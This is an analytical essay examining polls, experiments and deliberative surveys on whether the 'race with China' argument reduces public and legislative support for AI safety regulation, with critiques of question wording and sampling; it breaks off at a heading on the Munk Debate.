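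Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by clicks on the links and by whether anyone registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the plain description, stories increased engagement by 34% and expert information increased it by 28%. These are relative increases, so a rise from 5% of offices to 6.7% would count as 34%. Legislators responded equally to the competition and ethics frames. This was true regardless of party, according to *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), a summary of the study.

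The study is valuable because it is large and its participants were real policymakers' offices. However, clicking on a story shows interest in it and doesn't necessarily mean agreement. A legislator who already wants to regulate AI might open a story about China to prepare a reply, and a legislator moved by Williams's arrest might still vote against a bill. The researchers didn't measure support for regulation, and no office received both frames. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT, when many recipients had probably given AI little thought.

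### The case that the race argument works

The experiments may underestimate the effect of the race argument because Americans had already heard it. The race frame was the most common of CSET's four frames in news coverage by 2020, and Zhang and Dafoe's participants read a version of it before anything else. Reading that China might win has little effect on someone who already believes it, and many Americans probably did. In the same 2018 survey, 53% of those asked about China rated its AI research above average or the best in the world, compared with 46% of those asked about the US.

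Distrust of the rival government also helps anyone arguing against joint limits. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in the US and China, in which people trusted their own government most on AI and the rival government least. Sacks's claim that others won't follow American rules is easy to believe for people who already distrust China. A warning can persuade them that AI is dangerous without changing that belief.

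The race argument can also affect policy without convincing the public if it convinces lawmakers. Abiri describes the arms race narrative as a central argument for limiting regulation in the US and says it has weakened both domestic rules and international agreements. He quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said when announcing a 2025 hearing that America should "outrace" China in innovation instead of burdening developers with European-style regulation. Transformer reports that the day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War".

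This last point is the most important and the hardest to test, because politicians use arguments that suit positions they already hold. Cruz might have opposed the same rules on grounds of cost or free speech even if China had no AI industry. A senator quoting an argument isn't evidence that it changed his vote.

### The case that it does not

In the only experiment to test a stay-ahead message, the message did not increase support even for military spending, the policy it recommended. If the argument can't directly increase support for beating China, it seems unlikely to do better at reducing support for safety rules, which follows less directly from it. People may have shown no change because they had already heard the argument, but in that case repeating it would have little further effect.

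In the same experiment, a warning changed opinion even though everyone had just read about the arms race. Views on investment and cooperation were nearly unrelated, so the large majorities who care about American leadership can't be counted as opponents of limits. Many of them would support both leadership and limits, and some choose safety when they have to pick one in a poll. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority preferred stricter rules even if the US lost its lead.

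The email study suggests the same about legislators, who showed no more interest in competition with China than in a wrongful arrest. They might have shown more if the race argument were unusually powerful with politicians, though by 2021 few of them had yet had to vote on a law that companies said would help China.

The case against the race argument is stronger for public opinion on military AI, where at least one reasonably large randomized experiment exists. The argument's effect on support for regulation is untested. A single message about military spending, read once in 2018, is a poor substitute for an advertisement claiming that a particular bill would give China the lead. People who support both racing China and regulating AI also haven't had to choose between them.

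## Polls that attach the objection to the question

Some pollsters have made people choose between strict rules and American competitiveness. In March 2025 the polling company Change Research asked 2,299 registered voters to choose between two answers, each stated with its drawback. One answer in the questionnaire (Change Research, 2025) was that the government should have "strict rules to make AI safe and fair", even if they slowed innovation and made American companies "less competitive globally". The other was for "fewer rules", so that the country could innovate fast and compete abroad, even if that meant greater risk from AI. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025) reports that 62% chose strict rules and 20% chose fewer.

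### What a forced choice measures

This kind of question is a forced choice, in which people pick one of two opposed positions or say they aren't sure. It measures which position they prefer after the pollster gives a consideration for each side.

The poll doesn't measure how much either consideration changed anyone's mind, because no comparable group answered a plain version of the question. In the four-group design described earlier, all 2,299 voters would belong to the group that saw both messages. If support for strict rules would have been 75% without any mention of costs, the objection reduced it by 13 points. If it would have been 55%, naming both sides raised it by 7 points.

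The considerations are also very short, and "even if it increases AI risks" is a much weaker warning than Coxon's post. Under the strict option, AI would be "safe and fair", so some people may have chosen it because they worry about discrimination, without considering catastrophe.

Still, a forced choice is a good test of the common suspicion that people support AI rules in polls only because nobody has told them the possible downsides. Voters polled by Change Research chose strict rules by three to one after the pollsters told them that American companies might suffer.

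Many of those voters were probably already pessimistic about AI. In a February 2026 survey of 1,741 registered voters, Change Research found that 70% expected AI to make their lives somewhat or very different within five years. Of that group, 43% expected the change to be negative and 25% positive.

### Naming China

The 2025 question mentioned global competition but not China. In April 2026 Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters a version in which stricter rules might mean ceding the American lead in AI to China, and a majority again preferred the rules. The company's article gives no percentage, so we can't tell whether naming China reduced support for the rules.

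It may have done so among Republicans. In 2025 a majority of each party chose strict rules. The 2026 article says only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, which would be true even if only 45% wanted it and 40% didn't. The difference may come from looser wording in the article or from the year of news between the two surveys.

The 2025 survey also asked about American policies to slow China's development of AI. According to Change Research, 65% thought keeping the lead over China was a worthwhile goal, including 80% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats. Since 62% of the same voters chose strict rules, at least 27% (62 + 65 − 100) held both views, and the real overlap is probably larger.

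The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" for AI, had asked about the race a year earlier. In its June 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans, reported by TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the careful approach meant holding back tools that could help terrorists or hostile countries attack the US, so someone worried about China had a reason to choose it. The poll shows that people like caution when it also promises protection from rivals, which is much easier to support than caution that might help those rivals.

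### What the 78% were choosing against

The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%, and states that its forced choices had "each option paired against its strongest objection".

The wording of the question doesn't support that description. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) prints every question in full. Under the "no regulation" option, AI systems would not be subject to regulatory requirements, "all responsibility for illegal activity would fall on ...", and their producers would face no additional regulation. The option didn't mention China, innovation, medical progress or any other reason to prefer it. The "regulatory guardrails" option mentioned "preventing AI from being used to create bioweapons and from evading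 human control".

So one side came with a catastrophe warning and the other with no argument. The 78% result shows that people prefer rules against extreme dangers to no rules, but not whether they would still prefer them after hearing the race argument. The same limit applies to the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, which reports that respondents preferred guardrails to no regulation by 81% to 6% in states with competitive Senate races and by 81% to 8% in toss-up House districts.

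Some other questions in the June survey did include an objection. The table lists seven questions, five with an objection, ordered by support for the safety side.

| What people were choosing | Reason given for the other side | Safety side | Other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails, or no regulation | None | 78% | 8% |
| Safety tests required by law before release: support or oppose | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71% | 13% |
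| Government safety review, or helping companies develop AI quickly | Innovating quickly, staying ahead of foreign competitors | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | Red tape, slower American innovation | 68% | 20% |
| Required review of models, or voluntary review | None | 65% | 22% |
| Testing by government experts: support or oppose | Too much influence over companies, slower American AI | 59% | 23% |
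| Safety standards shared with other countries: support or oppose | Foreign influence over US companies, China carrying on without restrictions | 55% | 26% |

The safety side won all seven, with margins of 29 to 58 points in the five that included an objection. These results are better evidence than the 78%.

The rows differ in more than the objection. Neither guardrails nor required review was paired with an opposing argument, yet guardrails led by 70 points and required review by 43. Guardrails may have done so well partly because the alternative, "no regulation," is an extreme position, while voluntary review, the alternative to required review, sounds like a reasonable compromise.

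Shared international standards had the narrowest lead. This was also the only question on safety rules whose opposing argument named China, objecting that other countries' rules could slow America down "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". The race argument may have narrowed the lead, but the proposal was also different, and people may dislike giving foreign governments influence over American companies whatever China does. The AI Policy Institute reports 59% to 78% support for federal oversight across eight ways of asking, which don't include the question about international standards.

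The questions that included an objection weren't otherwise neutral. In the choice between safety review and developing AI quickly, the safety option listed cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to critical infrastructure, while the other option mentioned only American companies developing AI quickly. In the drug-review question, light-touch oversight meant the government would "step in mainly after problems occur", wording that few supporters of light regulation would choose.

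Three statements in the survey had even higher support, at 82% to 86%: that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", that Congress should address the risk of losing control, and that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. None was paired with an opposing statement, and people tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them, so these numbers are the least useful for judging how people respond when they hear both sides.

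### The same ban against two rivals

A poll result can change a great deal without anyone changing their mind. The June survey's questions about data centers show how.

In one question, people chose between allowing no new data centers in their community and allowing them with no AI-specific regulation. They preferred the ban by 57% to 21%. Another question kept the ban but changed the alternative to data centers whose AI systems would have "guardrails", which could include safety requirements, transparency rules and retraining for workers. People preferred that alternative to the ban by 47% to 38%.

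Support for the ban fell by 19 points although its wording hadn't changed. The drop could occur without anyone being persuaded. A voter who prefers regulated data centers to a ban, and a ban to unregulated data centers, will vote for the ban in one question and against it in the other without contradicting herself.

The survey also asked about making it "illegal for the time being" to build AI systems more powerful than today's, until research had shown them to be safe. This is a more dramatic case, which the AI Policy Institute plays down. Many people who issue catastrophe warnings want something close to such a ban.

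| Option | Against no regulation | Against guardrails | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on more powerful AI | 63% | 21% | 42 points |
| Ban on local data centers | 57% | 38% | 19 points |

About two-thirds of the support for banning more powerful AI disappears when people can choose guardrails instead, compared with a third of the support for banning local data centers. People probably also dislike data centers because of problems that AI rules can't fix, such as noise or electricity bills. Democrats split between the data-center ban and guardrails, at 44% each, while Republicans preferred guardrails by 54% to 29%.

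Using answers from the same people, a campaigner could truthfully report that 63% of voters would ban more powerful AI, or that only 21% would. In both sets of questions, voters preferred guardrails to a ban and a ban to no rules, so anyone who chooses which two options to offer can make the ban look popular or unpopular.

The questions weren't a randomized test of wording. The AI Policy Institute says it used split-sample experiments, in which different people answer different versions, for several topics. But its *AI Crosstabs* (2026) show 1,006 or 1,007 people answering each of the six consecutive questions about testing and review, so each person saw a run of similar choices. People who have already voted for safety five times may do so a sixth time to be consistent. The list of results marks questions that only some respondents answered, and the data center questions aren't marked.

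### When only regulation has a cost

The AI Policy Institute attached a danger to one side of its 78-to-8 question and nothing to the other. The reverse is rarer, but the Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026), which the pollster Scott Rasmussen conducted on 9 and 10 March, is a clear example.

Rasmussen asked voters whether the bigger risk was "letting companies develop AI programs with limited government regulation" or imposing strict regulations "that might allow countries like China to become the world leader in AI development". The question includes the race argument in the description of regulation but doesn't mention what unregulated AI might do. An AI company or its allies would want wording like this, although Napolitan paid for the survey as a service to its own members.

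More people still saw limited regulation as the bigger risk, by 43% to 33%, with 23% unsure. The 10-point lead is about twice its margin of error. Together with the earlier polls, this suggests roughly how responses vary with the arguments presented.

| Poll | Harm named for the light-regulation side | Harm named for the strict-regulation side | Result | Safety's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Guardrails would prevent bioweapons and AI evading human control | None | 78–8 | 70 |
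| Change Research, March 2025 | More AI risks | Slower innovation, less competitive companies | 62–20 | 42 |
| Napolitan, March 2026 | None | China might become the world leader | 43–33 | 10 |

The comparison between Change Research and Napolitan is more informative because both polls mention international competition. When the question states a drawback for each side, strict rules lead by 42 points. When it states a drawback only for regulation, concern about too little regulation leads by 10 points. If wording explains most of that difference, a pollster can remove about three-quarters of safety's lead by mentioning China and leaving out the danger.

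It is hard to know how much of the difference comes from wording. Rasmussen asked which risk is greater, not which policy people want, and someone may fear Chinese dominance more than careless companies while still supporting safety tests. The samples and dates also differ. Opinion of AI worsened between the polls. Napolitan found that the share of voters who thought programs like ChatGPT were good for America fell from 48% in July 2025 to 39% in March 2026, while the share who thought they were bad rose from 28% to 39%. That should have widened safety's lead in 2026, so the effect of the wording may be larger than the table suggests.

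A pollster could cheaply test the effect of the clause about AI risks by asking a random half of a sample the Change Research question and the other half the same question without that clause. With 500 people in each half, the poll would have an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point difference in support for strict rules, which is less than half the 19-point gap between 62% and 43%.

Safety still leads under the least favorable of these wordings, but without a majority. Campaigners have a good case for saying that most Americans want strict rules even at the expense of competitiveness, but not for saying that opposing arguments won't matter, because about a quarter of the voters in the Napolitan poll weren't sure and could side with either.

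The lead is smallest among young voters. In the June survey, 44% of voters aged 18 to 34 supported a formal safety review after hearing that it could create red tape and slow innovation, and 35% opposed it, according to the AI Policy Institute. That group had only 215 people, so the margin of error on the 9-point lead is about 12 points. Among voters aged 65 and over, 74% supported the review and 12% opposed it.

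### A lead that few people think America has

A forced choice about "ceding the lead" implies that the US is ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) suggests that most Americans don't believe this. Only 12% thought the US was more advanced than China in developing AI, while 36% thought China was ahead, 18% thought the two were level, and 33% weren't sure.

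Believing that China is already ahead could make someone more or less willing to support regulation. She may feel that America has no lead for regulation to put at risk, or she may be more anxious to avoid any further delay. Either way, Change Research's voters and the politicians who talk about protecting America's lead may have been imagining different situations.

In Pew's survey, 43% of respondents said it was extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in AI. A majority rated it lower, with 34% calling it somewhat important and 22% calling it not too important or not important at all.

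Older Americans care more about leadership than younger ones do, and they also favor safety review more. Leadership was extremely or very important to 56% of people aged 65 and over and to 26% of those under 30. When the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between safety review and helping companies develop AI quickly, the oldest group chose review by 78% to 9% and the 18-to-34 group by 55% to 28%. If people saw leadership and safety rules as competing goals, the oldest group should have been the least keen on review. These are two different surveys, and older people are also more worried about AI in general, but the pattern fits the arms-race experiment's finding that views on the race and views on limits are nearly separate.

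The race argument can even favor government restrictions on AI. In the June survey, 71% gave priority to keeping powerful AI "out of the hands of America's enemies" and maintaining a strategic advantage, while 17% preferred giving developers freedom to innovate and bring AI's benefits to the public. Voters also supported export controls on AI by 64% to 16%, after being given critics' argument that the controls could hurt American companies' competitiveness.

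### Five quotations without names

When pollsters write their own version of an opponent's argument, critics can always complain that the opponent would have put it better. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that opposes federal laws to block state AI regulation, avoided this by quoting public figures. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes the survey of almost 6,200 Americans, in a national sample and larger samples from six states. Everyone saw the quotations in random order, without the speakers' names.

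| Speaker | What the quotation claims | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must "cultivate moral discernment" | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Faster scientific progress will bring enormous gains in quality of life | 38% |
| David Sacks | The US must help its companies win and remove red tape | 35% |
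| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is "a moral obligation" | 32% |

The two critical or cautionary quotations did better than the three favorable ones. Sacks's quotation, the closest to the race argument, still had more people agreeing (35%) than disagreeing (21%). The other 44% did neither and might still be persuaded. Agreement and disagreement with Andreessen's were almost equal, with 31% disagreeing. The benefits argument evidently does better when it promises scientific progress than when it presents AI as a duty.

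But the quotations were not evenly matched. The Pope's call for justice and "a genuine reverence for life" is hard to disagree with, and someone could endorse both it and Sacks's call for less red tape without contradiction. None of the five quotations warned of extinction or loss of control, so Hawley's 44% measures resentment of a "rich and powerful elite", not agreement with a catastrophe warning. Toscano and Stone say they tried to word their questions neutrally, but several respondents complained that the survey was biased in favor of AI.

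The same survey included a randomized question about candidates. Each person considered either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district, who took one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits to generate power for AI data centers. People said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

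Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about limiting state regulation and speeding up power permits, but those in the six states were more negative. Republicans in Michigan and Louisiana were the most willing to turn against a candidate who wanted to block state rules.

Toscano and Stone warn that people's reports of how they would vote deserve some skepticism. The experiment also measures only how voters react to a position when they haven't heard the candidate defend it or an opponent attack it. In a campaign, a Republican who wants to block state rules would say that fifty different sets of rules help China, and his critics would accuse him of protecting technology companies. None of the three positions tested was about catastrophic risk.

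### Packages of rules in seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, reports the largest test of how people weigh safety against innovation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Participants read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks in the workplace, policing or warfare, then compared two invented proposals for regulating it.

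The proposals varied at random in their aim, who would be in charge, and whether they were national or international. People chose proposals aimed at safety roughly 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation roughly 44% of the time. The gaps for the other two features were about a quarter as large.

That understates the preference, because in many pairs both proposals had the same aim, and then one aimed at safety had to win and another had to lose. If the features varied independently, the two proposals had different aims in about half of the pairs. Safety must then have won about 62% of those pairs, because

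0.5 × 62% + 0.5 × 50% = 56%.

If Lundgren and Tallberg never paired two identical proposals, the figure would be slightly lower, about 60%. Among people who picked a side, 76% chose safety in Change Research's poll and 57% did in Napolitan's. The balanced experiment's result falls between the two, so safety's advantage is real but smaller than the lopsided polls imply.

The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US. Of the seven countries, it was weakest in China, where it pointed the same way but wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.072). The preference was about the same in all three areas, including warfare, where one might expect the race argument to do best. Left-right ideology made no difference, but people who saw AI as riskier or less predictable preferred safety more strongly.

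The experiment presented innovation as an aim of regulation and gave people no option to reject rules altogether. Even the less popular proposals scored above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. The experiment therefore shows what kind of regulation people prefer, but not how many would give up regulation to win a race, since neither proposal included a warning about China.

Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else. Legislators and their staff mostly come from that group, so they may favor safety less strongly than the general public does in polls.

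## Surveys that brief people on both sides first

The Program for Public Consultation, at the University of Maryland's School of Public Policy, gives each objection a paragraph, whereas a poll question has room for only a clause. It calls its method a policymaking simulation because participants go through roughly what a legislator does before a vote.

### How the simulation works

Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe the method the Program used for its first AI survey. It used the same method in 2025, and the questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), shows what participants read at each step:

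1. A general briefing explained what AI is and listed benefits, such as detecting tumors earlier, and dangers. It mentioned that some experts fear AI programs could become uncontrollable and cause massive harm, and that others think these fears are exaggerated.
2. Participants read a specific proposal, for example that the government should test certain AI programs before release.
3. They read an argument for the proposal and rated it very convincing, somewhat convincing, somewhat unconvincing or very unconvincing. Then they rated an argument against it in the same way, and usually more of each.
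4. They read the proposal again and rated how acceptable it was from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable".
5. Only then did they say whether they favored or opposed it.

The Program surveyed 1,202 American adults from opt-in online panels between 30 July and 7 August 2025, with a margin of error of about 3 points. It removed people who rushed through the text or gave the same answer to every question. Participants read 26 arguments, 13 on each side, in about 20 minutes.

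### Six proposals

The longest part of the survey was about "pre-testing". Under this proposal, new AI programs that help decide who gets a loan, a job, government benefits or medical coverage would have to pass tests run by the government or an approved third party. The tests would check for illegal behavior, weak data protection and bias, and a program that failed could not go into general use.

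The table shows the share of people who found each side's arguments very or somewhat convincing, and the share who favored each proposal at the end.

| Proposal | Arguments for | Arguments against | Favor | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test decision-making AI before release | 77–84% | 59–69% | 79% | 84% | 81% | 63% |
| Audit decision-making AI already in use | none shown | none shown | 78% | 82% | 78% | 65% |
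| Make companies disclose training data on request | 78–80% | 59–66% | 74% | 77% | 76% | 61% |
| Label deepfakes (realistic AI fakes of people or events) | 83–84% | 53–57% | 80% | 83% | 81% | 65% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 82% | 53–56% | 80% | 83% | 78% | 75% |
| Seek a treaty banning weapons that fire without a human decision | 74–81% | 60–64% | 74% | 75% | 77% | 63% |

A majority found each of the 13 arguments against the proposals convincing, but a much larger majority supported each of the six proposals. The next table summarizes each objection and gives its rating in both years. The 2024 ratings come from the Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

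| Proposal | Argument against it | Convincing, 2025 | Convincing, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Government should wait for clear evidence of a problem; caution "will hurt innovation", raise prices and cost people some of AI's benefits | 60% | 51% |
| Testing | Industry can move faster than government and has already promised to test its products | 64% | 59% |
| Testing | Companies are already legally liable if their AI causes harm | 62% | 56% |
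| Testing | Companies that harm customers lose them, so the market will solve the problem | 59% | 49% |
| Testing | Federal bureaucrats would put their own political bias into the tests | 69% | 66% |
| Disclosure | Data could leak and expose companies' intellectual property | 59% | 60% |
| Disclosure | Government should have to persuade a judge before searching private property | 66% | 68% |
| Deepfake labels | Existing laws, such as those on defamation, already punish harmful fakes | 53% | 40% |
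| Deepfake labels | Labels restrict free expression, and people would trust any fake without one | 57% | 53% |
| Campaign ban | Defamation law already covers fake videos of opponents | 53% | 44% |
| Campaign ban | Deepfakes have good uses, such as showing a hospital a candidate wants to build | 56% | 45% |
| Weapons treaty | Such weapons are more accurate and protect soldiers, and countries that don't sign or that cheat would gain an advantage | 60% | 54% |
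| Weapons treaty | Existing treaties already ban weapons that can't tell civilians from soldiers | 64% | 60% |

### Convinced, and still in favor

At least 48% of participants (69 + 79 − 100) must have found the argument about biased bureaucrats convincing and still favored testing. For the argument about innovation, the same calculation gives at least 39%.

Steven Kull, the Program's director, explained this by saying people are wary of regulation but "clearly more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI" (University of Maryland, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The answers give this some support. One argument for testing was that caution is better "even if it means slowing down some innovation", and 84% found it convincing. At least 44% therefore found both that argument and the innovation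 objection convincing. They can believe that testing slows some innovation and still think it worthwhile.

People may also find an argument convincing without changing their decision because it convinces them only weakly. Most people who were convinced by an argument against testing called it only somewhat convincing. Between 19% and 25% found each one very convincing, compared with 33% to 47% for the arguments in favor.

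An argument can also lower someone's support without changing their vote. If the arguments against testing moved everyone down one point on the 0-to-10 scale, someone who went from 9 to 8 would still favor testing, and only people near the middle would switch. In the survey, 70% rated testing above 5, 15% rated it 5, and 15% rated it lower. But the Program asked for this rating only after people had read the arguments, so we can't tell whether anyone's rating changed.

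Someone can also accept an objection but think the proposal already deals with it. For example, a person who distrusts federal officials could support independent testing, which the proposal allowed.

The final question may also have hidden some doubt, since it asked people to favor or oppose the proposal and almost everyone picked one. In the Napolitan poll about regulation and China, by contrast, 23% were unsure. At least 9% of participants favored testing even though they had rated it no better than "just tolerable".

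### What the ratings measure

The party results suggest another explanation, which is a problem for anyone using such ratings to measure a message's strength. The table gives the average rating of the five arguments on each side of the testing proposal.

| Group (2025) | Convinced by arguments for testing | Convinced by arguments against | Favor testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 83% | 68% | 84% |
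| Democrats | 83% | 60% | 81% |
| Independents | 74% | 56% | 63% |

Republicans found the arguments against testing most convincing and also supported testing the most, while independents were lowest on both. If the ratings measured how far each argument pushed people toward opposition, we would expect roughly the reverse.

Independents gave lower ratings to arguments on both sides. Nearly half of them (46%) had heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI, compared with 27% of Republicans. Some people may find almost any sensible paragraph convincing, while others, perhaps less interested in the subject, are reluctant to endorse anything. If so, the ratings partly measure a person's general willingness to agree. The AI Impacts polls had a similar problem, since participants rated an irrelevant argument about music as one of the more compelling reasons to fear AI.

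These are group averages, and the pattern could differ among individuals. Within each party, people who found the objections convincing may well have been more likely to oppose testing. To find out, the Program would have to compare each person's ratings with their vote.

### What changed between 2024 and 2025

The first survey ran from 16 to 23 February 2024 and covered 3,610 registered voters, and its results were published in March. The testing proposal and all ten arguments about it were worded the same in both years.

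On average, 56% of people found the arguments against testing convincing in 2024, and 63% did in 2025. The figure for the arguments in favor fell from 85% to 82%. Support for testing barely changed, going from 81% to 79%, so the higher ratings for the arguments against it evidently didn't turn into opposition.

Between the two surveys, the average rating of the arguments against testing rose from 59% to 68% among Republicans and from 53% to 60% among Democrats. Yet Republican support for testing rose from 76% to 84%, while Democratic support fell from 88% to 81%. Republican support also rose by 8 points for audits and 10 for disclosure, but didn't change for either deepfake proposal. Testing, audits and disclosure would all give federal officials new powers over companies, and a Republican president had taken office between the surveys. Some people may have been judging who would use the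 powers, though the Program didn't test this explanation.

Overall support fell most for the weapons treaty, from 81% to 74%. The treaty was also the only proposal whose opponents argued that rivals would gain an advantage. Participants had read the same argument in 2024, so its presence alone doesn't explain the drop. The race argument's rating rose by 6 points, while the rating of the main argument for the treaty fell by 8, from 89% to 81%.

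These comparisons are uncertain because the samples differ. The 2024 survey included only registered voters, while the 2025 survey included all adults and used a different panel. The share of independents who had heard little or nothing about AI's recent development rose from 26% to 46%, which is very unlikely to be a change in what the same kind of people knew. The rise probably comes from including people who don't vote. That could also explain part of the fall in independents' support for testing, from 71% to 63%.

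### No group without the arguments

Like the forced-choice polls, these surveys have no comparison group, so they can't show how much the arguments changed support. The Program also didn't ask people's opinions beforehand, whereas Stanford's deliberative polls survey participants before they meet for discussion.

Ordinary polls give a rough idea of what people think before they are briefed. *Artificial Intelligence*, from Voice of the People, an organization that works with the Program, lists several. In April 2025, a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll found that 58% of people agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI, 17% disagreed and 24% did neither. Among those who took a side, 77% wanted strict regulation, close to the 79% who favored testing before release after reading ten arguments. This fits with the idea that hearing both sides changed little overall, but the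 two questions asked about different policies, and wording alone can change poll results by 10 points or more.

The audit proposal, which 78% of participants favored, is a weak comparison within the survey. Participants read no arguments about audits, but they had just read ten about testing the same kind of AI, and most of those apply equally well to audits.

The Program could easily have created a proper comparison. In 2024 it randomly divided its sample into thirds so that each person answered only some of the questions. It could have had one of those thirds vote on testing without reading any arguments. With about 1,200 people in each third, the comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 5 points, ignoring the weighting.

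Still, the surveys add to the evidence from forced-choice polls that people support rules even when they know the objections. Respondents saw several paragraphs of opposing arguments, and large majorities favored the proposals.

### The order, the reviewers and the missing argument

The published questionnaires show a single order for the arguments in both years. On testing, each of the five exchanges began with an argument in favor and ended with one against. The final argument against, about biased bureaucrats, was also the one people found most convincing. If the last message has an advantage, as it did in some of the experiments on other issues, this order worked against testing, and 79% may be an underestimate. But people reread a short description of the proposal before voting, which may have offset this. On the weapons treaty, arguments in favor came both first and last.

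Experts on each side of the debate reviewed the whole text, and Kull and colleagues say they revised it in response. The researchers aimed to present the strongest arguments each side was making. The acknowledgements in the 2024 report don't name the reviewers, but the questionnaire cites sources for many of the objections. These include the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, and writing published by the Federalist Society and the Cato Institute, both skeptical of regulation. This makes the objections harder to dismiss as straw men than those in the "techno-optimistic" script that Engagious wrote for its focus groups.

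Even so, the most prominent objection is missing, which is that regulating AI would stop the US from becoming globally dominant in it. The University of Maryland's announcement begins with the White House's AI Action Plan, which opposes regulation for this reason. But none of the arguments against testing, audits or disclosure mentioned China or any other rival. The closest was the claim, in the second half of an argument against the weapons treaty, that countries or terrorist groups outside the treaty would gain an advantage and that "we should not tie our arm behind our back". Respondents rated this together with claims about accuracy and soldiers' safety, so the 60% rating can't be assigned to the point about rivals alone.

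Supporters of regulation, by contrast, were allowed to appeal to American competitiveness. They argued that testing would strengthen confidence in American AI products and, in 2024, that a single federal AI agency would help the US lead in setting global standards. The second argument convinced 80%. The surveys therefore provide a good deal of evidence on how regulation fares against complaints about innovation and bureaucracy, but almost none on how it fares against the race argument.

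### How much of this is about catastrophe

The arguments for testing in 2025 were mostly about ordinary harm. One described an AI program that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, after which some lost their homes. Others were about health insurers using AI to reject claims and banks using it in ways that disadvantaged minorities, older people and women. The closest any came to a catastrophe warning was the claim that AI could harm millions of people "even in ways we can't yet anticipate".

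The general briefing mentioned uncontrollable AI and the reply that such fears are exaggerated, with a note that the survey would return to these concerns later. In 2025, the only later proposal about a danger on that scale was the weapons treaty, whose supporters described a swarm of thousands of drones attacking a city. Someone who favors testing software that screens loan applications may or may not want limits on advanced AI systems.

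The 2024 survey came much closer. About 2,400 of its participants considered a treaty on "large-scale AI programs". Member countries would agree on rules, including that humans must always be able to shut the programs down, and an international agency would inspect the programs. The briefing said that some experts feared AI could escape human control and cause massive harm, and that other experts called this unrealistic and not based on evidence. It then cited a survey in which more than half of AI experts saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, possibly including human extinction.

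People read a catastrophe warning, a short version of the overhype argument and then a statistic that supported the warning. Next they read one argument for the treaty and one against it. The argument for it was that powerful AI programs "could even go rogue" and try to eliminate humans, and 85% found this convincing. The argument against it was that a global agency would violate national sovereignty and abuse its power, and 58% found this convincing. After reading both, 77% favored the treaty, including 71% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats.

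The 85% is a large majority for a strict international policy, among people who had read that some experts dismiss the danger. But the argument in favor also warned about hacked power grids and deepfakes used to interfere in other countries' politics, so supporters did not necessarily agree about extinction. The briefing gave the overhype argument only one sentence, and respondents did not rate it. The opponents' argument objected only to the policy and did not dispute the danger.

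The proposal's origins show why opponents might choose that approach. The questionnaire lists its sources as OpenAI, the UN Secretary-General, and an article by Anka Reuel and Gary Marcus. Marcus wanted an international agency for AI even though he dismissed talk of extinction, and in 2026 he told the public not to worry about Coxon's scenario.

The Program dropped this treaty from its 2025 survey, but a question on regulating large-scale AI returned in 2026, in a survey of politically competitive places. According to Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026*, every proposal had two-thirds support among both Democrats and Republicans in nearly all of the states and districts surveyed. The series covers 12 states and 28 House districts, listed in the group's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?*, and leaves out several competitive districts whose boundaries had recently changed. Campaigns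 are likely to spend heavily on advertising in the places surveyed, so voters there may hear the arguments again in a much less balanced form.

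## Debates and talks with a vote before and after

Unlike the Program for Public Consultation, some organizers of debates and public talks ask their audience for its opinion at the start and again at the end. The best examples on AI catastrophe are a debate in 2023 and a book talk in 2026. A third project asked forecasters for their estimates before and after eight weeks of arguing with each other.

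### The Munk Debate

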